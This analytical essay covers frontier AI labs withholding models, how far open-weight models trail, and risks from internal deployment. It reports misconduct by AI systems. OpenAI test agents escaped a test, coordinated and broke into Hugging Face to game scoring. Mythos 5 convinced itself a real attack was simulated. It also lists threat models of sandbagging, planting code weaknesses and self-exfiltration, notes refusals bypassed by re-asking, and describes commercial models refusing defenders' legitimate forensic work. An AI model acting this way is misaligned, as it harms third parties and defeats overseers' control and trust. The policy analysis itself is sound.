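Some people have tried to show that public or smaller models could do what Mythos Preview did. For example, AISLE tested small models, but only on code that its researchers had already picked out. Security firms such as AISLE benefit if customers believe they can get good protection without a restricted model.

*OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model and calls that model just as good, though it needs more scaffolding (the instructions and programs that direct a model's work). A skilled team can build scaffolding, so a weaker model may be enough for a government agency or a professional criminal group. Amateurs benefit more from a model that needs little guidance, so withholding one holds back amateurs more than professionals.

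In April, Anthropic stressed how far Mythos Preview exceeded other models, but in the dispute over the export order it stressed how much could be done with weaker models. Both claims can be true because they concern different tasks, but each suited the company at the time. AISI's comparison is more useful than the others because AISI has no model to sell, although it depends on companies for early access.

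### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model with the same skill would end the protection for good, because its developer could neither filter requests nor recall it.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. That test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

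Epoch AI's 8-point gap is the average daily difference between the best open and closed scores, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 11. Its gap in months measures the age of the closed models that open models have matched. Because progress is uneven, neither gap can be calculated from the other. Epoch AI thinks its estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

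AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at The Last Ones. It then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates.

| Open-weight model | On the short tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
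| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. Its tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

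GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models that came just before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A first indication came when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested whether Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, could exploit flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not block the exploit attempts.

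Kimi K3 was much closer on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index to count the days between an open model's release and that of the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so each figure depends on the measurement date.

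Anthropic forecast that others would match Mythos Preview's hacking skills in 6 to 12 months. OpenAI seems to have done so sooner. The forecast may prove about right for open-weight developers, since Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos Preview almost four months after Anthropic announced it.

### Who a delay holds back

A delay of several months affects some people more than others. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares the effects using a mathematical model in which a laboratory has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep access controlled, give chosen defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any.

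Commey considers three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute for a withheld model by stealing weights, distilling a model that a company sells, or using a foreign one. Defenders, such as the maintainers of open-source software, often have fewer ways to get a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is cheap and public.

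The model assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ (lambda), so its average wait is 1/λ years. It also assumes that one group's search does not affect another's, that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from published weights.

Under these assumptions, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release gives the ability to everyone, so the expected ability it adds for a group, compared with withholding, is

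q × e^(−λt)

where q is the model's usefulness to that group. If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, release adds more for whichever group is slower to find substitutes. Withholding therefore costs that group more.

In Commey's baseline example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table shows the results for one year, with q set to 1 for every group.

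| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | What immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Almost 100 percentage points |

Releasing the model helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries in this case, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how much damage those opportunistic attackers would do. Release would help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders if defenders find substitutes quickly and adversaries slowly, or if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

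Commey ranked the four options by totaling each one's benefits minus its harms over time, counting later years less, and subtracting a one-time penalty for releasing weights that nobody can take back. In the baseline, a head start followed by release narrowly beat immediate release with safeguards, and permanent control came third. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with hardly any safeguards in 6.8%.

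These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider. Nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders find substitutes, so Commey's model can help identify which facts matter but not what Anthropic should have done. The model also has no option that exactly matches Fable 5, which everyone can use through filters while Anthropic keeps the weights. All of Commey's options except controlled access end with public weights.

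The most useful result for judging Project Glasswing concerns the head start. It succeeds if a chosen defender has protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. The probability is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

where μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders put protections in place, λ is the adversaries' rate of finding substitutes, and T is the length of the head start in years. In the baseline, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5), and a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. In another of Commey's examples, defenders need two years and adversaries three months. The same head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

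Open-source maintainers look more like the slow defenders. By 2 November they were known to have patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, though some of those reports were recent. Helping them patch faster could add more protection than withholding the model for longer.

Filters can delay defenders too. Commey describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent in July. Its team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the stronger commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team had to finish the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers. This is a single case, so it does not show how often filters delay defenders.

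Publishing weights does not give everyone equal access either. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). A government or a large company can afford that, but most open-source maintainers and amateur hackers cannot. They can rent the model from a company that hosts it, but the host can see and refuse their requests. The groups that can run a private copy of a model this large without safeguards are therefore mostly governments and large companies, which withholding was least likely to stop.

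### Whether hiding models would widen the lag

Supporters of withholding can reply that open-weight developers have caught up quickly because the leading companies kept selling their best models, which made distillation possible. If companies withhold more models, their competitors will lose that way of catching up.

The trend so far gives this reply little support. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides recent AI history into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024. In the current era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, they took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

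The trend is based on only three eras, and it depends on which closed model counts as the first leader. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5. The leading models were on sale for most of this period, so the trend cannot show what would happen if companies withheld them.

Newer evidence suggests a longer lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, estimated that the lag was three to six months in September and could grow to nine. One reason is that American companies have improved their defences against distillation and now hide more of their models' reasoning. But Chinese developers have also had trouble getting chips because the US government tightened its rules on renting them computing power elsewhere in Asia, so a longer lag would not by itself show that withholding models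 had worked.

Comparing skills would be a better test of whether competitors rely heavily on distillation. American companies sell their models' programming ability to everyone but block most help with hacking, so models that depend on distillation should trail further in hacking than in programming. Kimi K3's results fit that pattern, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation. However, Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking, so researchers would need to see the same pattern in several models from different developers.

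Researchers would also need to count from a different date. The essay *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is the age of a closed model when an open model matches it, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long open models will take to match the newest closed model. A company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know the forward-looking gap, but nobody knows it until an open model catches up.

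Most published estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model went on sale, but its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If companies lengthen this period, open models could match each new release sooner and still fall further behind the companies' unreleased models. To detect this, researchers would need test scores for unreleased models and the dates when companies first used their models. OpenAI's perplexity scores from November provide a little of this data.

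A company that withholds a model can keep its lead by using the model and training the next one, but it risks losing that lead if it stops training. Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects will overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that American policymakers never say how large a lead would be enough, so they can always use China as a reason not to slow down.

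### Whether Chinese developers are holding back weights

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. If they stopped publishing weights, the restrictions of American companies would protect people for longer.

On 16 November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, its largest new model, only through its own service. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights were open. But Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, Alibaba promised to publish smaller models from the same series. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it had published one by 4 December.

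Other Chinese developers have limited what their models can do. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro but still published the weights. Reducing the ability itself could protect people better than adding a filter, because a user with the weights can run the model without the filter. It works only if the developer has removed the hacking ability, because users can often reverse training that merely teaches a model to refuse.

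The Chinese government may soon require more withholding. In October it proposed export controls on the most advanced AI models. The draft's thresholds include two trillion parameters, 10^26 calculations in training and a place among the world's top ten models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3 both exceed the parameter threshold. Foreigners could still use the models through an API, so the rules would mainly affect the transfer of weights. The public consultation ended on 15 November.

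The proposal does not amount to a ban on open models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had argued in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thought the government was showing that it could stop the flow of open models, without yet doing so.

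Even if Chinese labs stopped releasing open-weight models entirely, other developers would still supply them. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, open-weight models would have lagged by about six months in general ability instead of three.

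## What changes when the strongest models are used only inside the company

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the April announcement, and thousands of Google employees had access to Gemini 4 Argon when the public did not. Withholding a model guards against misuse by outsiders but does much less to prevent harm that starts inside the company, where the model may write software, help train other models and have access that no customer gets.

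### Two meanings of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about which models count as internally deployed. *AI behind closed doors* (Stix et al., 2025) includes a model only if its developer makes it available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) rejects that definition because it leaves out models that a company both uses and sells. The second paper includes any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the lab. These tasks shape the company's own AI research or infrastructure, and include research and engineering, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the systems that models run on.

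Mythos 5 counts as internally deployed under one of the two definitions but not the other. Anthropic's staff use it heavily, but vetted customers can use it too, so it does not meet the exclusive definition. A rule based on that definition would not cover its use at Anthropic. Yet if Mythos 5 corrupted the training data of a later model, the damage would be the same whether or not customers also had access. The definition that Charnock and colleagues propose fits that risk better. It is also narrower in one respect, because it excludes a model that only drafts a company's marketing emails.

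Charnock and colleagues prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that only, or almost only, the developer can use. These pose an extra problem because customers can't discover their faults through use and most researchers can't measure their capabilities, so outsiders have little idea what a thief could do with the weights. Even a company that released every model on the day it finished training would still have to monitor what its models did in its own systems.

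### Anthropic's Model 2

The public knows more about Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" than about most other unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August 2026 in a 186-page risk report, part of a series it publishes every three to six months. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post, lists the three dangers the report assesses: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

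Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller improvement than Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that researchers were using it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The article also mentions a Model 1, about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not expect to use widely.

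Two measurements give different impressions of how much better Model 2 was. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guessed that this score was too low because Anthropic had not bothered to give an internal model a full set of general skills. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A difference of a few points on this test may mean little, because Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview although Anthropic presented Mythos 5 as the stronger model. Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview is more convincing than its 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5.

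In its June system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. The risk report covers the period to 15 July, so Anthropic apparently had a better model within about five weeks of starting to sell what were then its best weights to the public as Fable 5.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures" about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, rather than to the new model. The dates support this. On 24 July, in the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. Six days later it disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests. One was an unreleased model, but the others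 were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

### Whether Anthropic withheld Model 2 for safety

Some accounts described Model 2 as another model too dangerous to release. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a summary on the OECD's incident monitor, states that Anthropic would not release it "due to increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks". The summary is labelled as AI-generated and carries a warning not to take it for the OECD's official view.

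Anthropic denied that Model 2 had ever been a candidate for release. It told Axios that it routinely trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", including Model 2. In the risk report, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company wrote only that it had no current plans to release the model externally.

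Anthropic's explanation fits the evidence better than the OECD page does. The higher risk rating covers the models Anthropic sells as well as Model 2. If a rating of "low" were reason enough to keep a model off the market, Anthropic would have had to withdraw Fable 5. Instead, it released Fable 5.1 two weeks later under the same rating. A company alarmed by a model's conduct also seems unlikely to let its staff use that model heavily.

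Still, Anthropic had reason to prefer this explanation, since it would have been awkward to admit relying daily on a model it considered unsafe for everyone else. Calling the model exploratory also doesn't explain why the company kept it exploratory. Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had expected companies to keep research models to themselves for that last reason.

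Model 2 therefore differs from GPT-6.1 Astra, whose scheduled launch OpenAI cancelled over specific faults. It is better evidence for what Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* predicted in April, that companies may come to routinely keep their best models for internal use. A company that trains many exploratory versions will often have one that beats whatever it sells, even if nobody decided to withhold it from the public.

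### How far ahead the companies are

In August, Anthropic's staff were using Model 2, while the public had Fable 5. The gap between them was probably small for general work, if the index is roughly right. It was wider where Fable 5 had filters, which covered hacking and some requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 to build such models, so the public was furthest behind in the skills that help produce the next model.

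Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. One of them may match Model 2. If so, the public has caught up with what Anthropic had in July but is still behind what the company has now.

Most clues about newer models come from mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced with the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Next Web reported in October that one of the results, on a case of the Hodge conjecture, had not gone through the standard procedure. OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

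Anthropic's most striking claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mills reported that one of the company's mathematicians had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof. Other mathematicians have to check the proof to establish that it is correct, which can take months or years if it is long. The Lean proofs are firmer evidence, provided someone has also checked that the formal statement means the same as the theorem OpenAI claims.

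Even a correct proof is a poor measure of the gap between unreleased and public models, because companies publish their successes. Outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed, how much computing the model used or how much the mathematicians contributed. They also can't test a public model on the same problems under the same conditions. An unreleased model could be extraordinary at mathematics but only slightly better than the public one at office work. The manuscripts make a wide gap in mathematics plausible, while the figures for Model 2 suggest a narrow gap in general ability, at least at Anthropic in the summer.

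Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was partly rating its own work. The index combines the work of released and unreleased models, so it doesn't measure the gap between them. It still shows why even a small gap could matter, because a company with a better model than anyone else can use it to build the next one.

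The effect on the speed of research is still uncertain. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. But in August the company reported that its progress was not yet twice as fast as before AI began to speed it up. It would start to worry about models improving themselves if progress reached that rate. Both statements can be true if experiments have to wait for chips, however quickly people write the code. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models.

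### What can go wrong before release

The clearest harm from unreleased models in 2026 was to Hugging Face, a model distributor. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of many agents between 11 and 13 July when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had asked them to do. According to Mills, the models responsible were unreleased.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had been communicating even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. International Business Times described their purpose more broadly as cheating on the evaluation.

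Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had not released the models, but that did not protect Hugging Face.

The disclosure led Anthropic to begin checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found the three break-ins that later raised its risk rating. In a follow-up letter, Representative Greg Casar's office complained that the earliest break-in dated from April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Mowshowitz reports that models in these tests had internet access by mistake 141,006 times. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated and went ahead.

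These failures are directly relevant to Anthropic's argument that the risk is low. The argument starts from the company's claim that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not pursue a harmful plan, such as sabotaging the company, without leaving signs in their written reasoning or actions. Anthropic accepts that several later steps of the argument fail if this claim is wrong.

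Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now, but doubted that Anthropic would notice the signs. The break-ins support his doubt. The models had not concealed what they did, but the break-ins went unnoticed for three months because nobody read the records. Anthropic found the evidence in its own records once it looked.

Most of the dangers that Anthropic considers do not depend on public access. The August report sets out eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. In six of them, the model could do the damage from inside the company:

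- It could do safety research badly on purpose, either in general or on selected projects.
- It could leave hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt the data used to train them.
- It could copy itself to computers outside the company, or keep running inside it without permission.

The other two involve undermining research at rival developers or decisions in governments, so withholding would help more with those.

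People inside the company can misuse a model too, and safeguards built for customers do not automatically apply to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to another disclosure in the August report. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run those filters on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, so for eleven months the public faced a safeguard that contractors did not. This doesn't show that any contractor sought or received dangerous help.

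When Mills asked Anthropic in November about the models it had not released, its spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of the models.

Internal use does have some safety advantages. A developer can record everything a model does, limit its tools and stop every copy at once. A model with the faults that appeared in July would have had far more opportunities to cause harm if millions of customers had been using it. But a company gains these advantages only if it treats its own use as risky. OpenAI did so on 7 August, when it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it disclosed Model 2 a week later. At the end of August, however, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier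 training for several weeks.

### Whether delaying release can add to the danger

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that governments and companies focused too much on testing models just before launch. METR thought these tests were probably necessary, because they can prevent outsiders from abusing a model. But it also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training, test for dangerous abilities earlier and keep the model secure throughout.

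AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in June 2026 when the US government had taken Fable 5 off the market, goes further, warning that withholding can make things worse. It describes a company using an AI system to do AI research, including building a stronger successor. If the first system is misaligned, it may pass its aims on to the successor. Safety tests before the successor's public launch would then come too late, since it might appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to launch it, who would also be under added pressure from competition.

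The essay argues that delay also leaves everyone else less prepared. Outside researchers have weaker systems to study, officials and voters underestimate what AI can do, and the few people with access to the best model gain power over the rest. It recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. A footnote even suggests releasing models that can nearly or fully automate AI research to the public before using them for that research.

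The essay favors release but accepts several arguments for withholding. Holding back the first model that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the risk in the short term. Release would also let competitors use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest drawback. Delaying release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use. The essay concludes that the benefits of release still outweigh these drawbacks, but explicitly presents this as a guess.

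The argument's weight depends on how close AI is to running AI research by itself. The sequence relies on a scenario rather than on past events, and by Anthropic's own estimate, people still led about three quarters of its research in August. The case for some delay in releasing Mythos Preview was stronger than the essay suggests, because defenders had thousands of software flaws to repair. According to the essay, models of that level did not threaten a global catastrophe, but a model can do serious damage well short of one.

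The essay is more persuasive about models like Model 2. Withholding it gave defenders no head start, because they could not use it and Anthropic did not publish a list of skills to prepare for, as it had for Mythos Preview. Withholding it mainly let Anthropic do research with a better model than anyone else had. The essay recognises that filters like those on Fable 5 are a partial solution, because they narrow the gap for most people without giving attackers and competitors the model's full capabilities.

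### What outsiders can find out

When a company releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, and customers soon discover some of what the card leaves out. An unreleased model may have no system card and no customers to examine it. The public heard about Model 2 because Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to covering internal models in its risk reports if they may pose risks beyond those of its public models. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, was grateful that it had volunteered so much alarming detail.

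Such reports can be slow to appear. The August report came out a month after the period it covered, and the next could come six months after that one. On that schedule, Anthropic could use a new model internally for about seven months before the public read about it.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They propose questions about a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and the company's rules for staff. Because some answers would be sensitive, they suggest a public summary with fuller details for regulators and trusted auditors. They would give priority to four items:

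- which worrying behaviours the company looks for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal use
- what share of changes to the systems that train frontier models a human expert reviews, and how

The second item would directly address the gap between internal and public models, and Anthropic's description of Model 2 is a partial example. The fourth would let outsiders see whether people still check the work as models take over more of it.

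Developers have reasons to object to disclosure. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. If one company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, others could feel pushed to do the same. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reporting and high-level summaries deal with most of these problems. They admit that a developer could still be embarrassed if a regulator dislikes what it reads, though finding a weakness early would be worth the embarrassment.

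Laws in two American states and a European code already ask companies about internal use, as Charnock and colleagues set out.

| Rules | What a company must report about internal use | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | The public |
| | A summary of its assessments of that risk, every quarter | The state, in confidence |
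| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | How it manages the same risks | The public |
| | A summary of the risks, every quarter | The state, in confidence |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | How it has used a model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies that have signed the European code have between 2 and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

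These rules cover unreleased models, which improves on requirements that apply only once a company launches a product. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose. In California, the public can read how a developer says it manages the risk, but the quarterly summaries of what it found go to officials.

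Outsiders also need some way to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later embarrass them. This deterrent works only if someone can compare the record with what happened. METR has had the best opportunities to do so. For a report published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, while reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw five passages that the public version omits and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

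SB 53 does not require evaluations by outsiders, so outside evaluators' access still depends largely on the companies' consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public purpose, had the authority to request an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so.

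## Whether company rules, agreements and laws make withholding routine

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, and OpenAI chose to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. If a rule had forced either decision, one could expect the same outcome for the next model with the same problem. But a rule only makes the outcome predictable if it has a clear trigger, someone other than the developer checks it, and the developer can't rewrite it once following it becomes expensive. Few of the rules existing or proposed in early December 2026 come close to meeting these conditions.

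| Rule | Trigger | Requirement | Who checks | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Models that may pose catastrophic risks | Published safety goals and regular risk reports | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model reaches the High or Critical level | Safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development too | An internal advisory group; OpenAI's leaders decide | OpenAI |
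| White House Accord | Training and deploying frontier models | Internal controls, outside assessment and a board committee | Assessors who work with the company | Signing was voluntary |
| Pachocki's proposed limits | Models reach an agreed perplexity score | No further progress until monitoring improves | Not specified | Not in force |
| The EU's AI Act | Among others, serious concern about a model's risks | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, if the Commission asks for it | The European Commission | EU lawmakers |
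| California's SB 53 | Among others, the release of a new frontier model | A public report, and compliance with the company's own safety framework | The state's attorney general | The state, though each company writes its own framework |

### Anthropic's policy without the pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how early company safety policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment if a developer's protections were too weak for the risks. The companies also reserved the right to revise these policies.

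Anthropic used that right in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause from version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this condition is that a pause by one developer doesn't prevent the danger if others carry on, and the danger may then come from a less careful company. A company with a long lead also loses least by pausing, so the revised policy calls for a pause mainly when it would do the company little harm. The decision now depends on competitors' progress as well as on the model's risks.

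Outsiders can criticise the self-graded goals and risk reports that remain, but a poor grade does not block a release. The policy also did not cover hacking when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so that decision, the year's best-known restriction, was not made under it.

### OpenAI's changing thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set fixed risk cut-offs for deploying and developing models. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) quotes them. OpenAI would score each model's risk on a four-level scale after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. The board could veto decisions.

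OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes two capability levels. Models with High capability need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys them, and those with Critical capability also need such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly admits the change and judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

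Neither the High nor the Critical level prohibits a release. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical, and within weeks it was selling the model, its first at that level, after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders had already disputed how strictly OpenAI applied the High level. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cited an allegation that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity but deployed it without certain safeguards that, some argued, the rating required. The group praised Anthropic's restraint over Mythos Preview but warned that little in current rules would make the next developer do the same.

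OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also fits the framework badly. OpenAI cancelled the model over its conduct, but the abilities that could trigger the framework's requirements in the 2025 version were in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. So neither company's published thresholds required its most striking act of withholding. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the cancellation as an ordinary product decision in a CNBC interview. If OpenAI's leaders see it that way, withholding could become routine through habit, without a rule requiring it.

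### Two answers in August

On 14 August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

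In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It gave two reasons: its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. It later reported restarting the largest run on 28 August.

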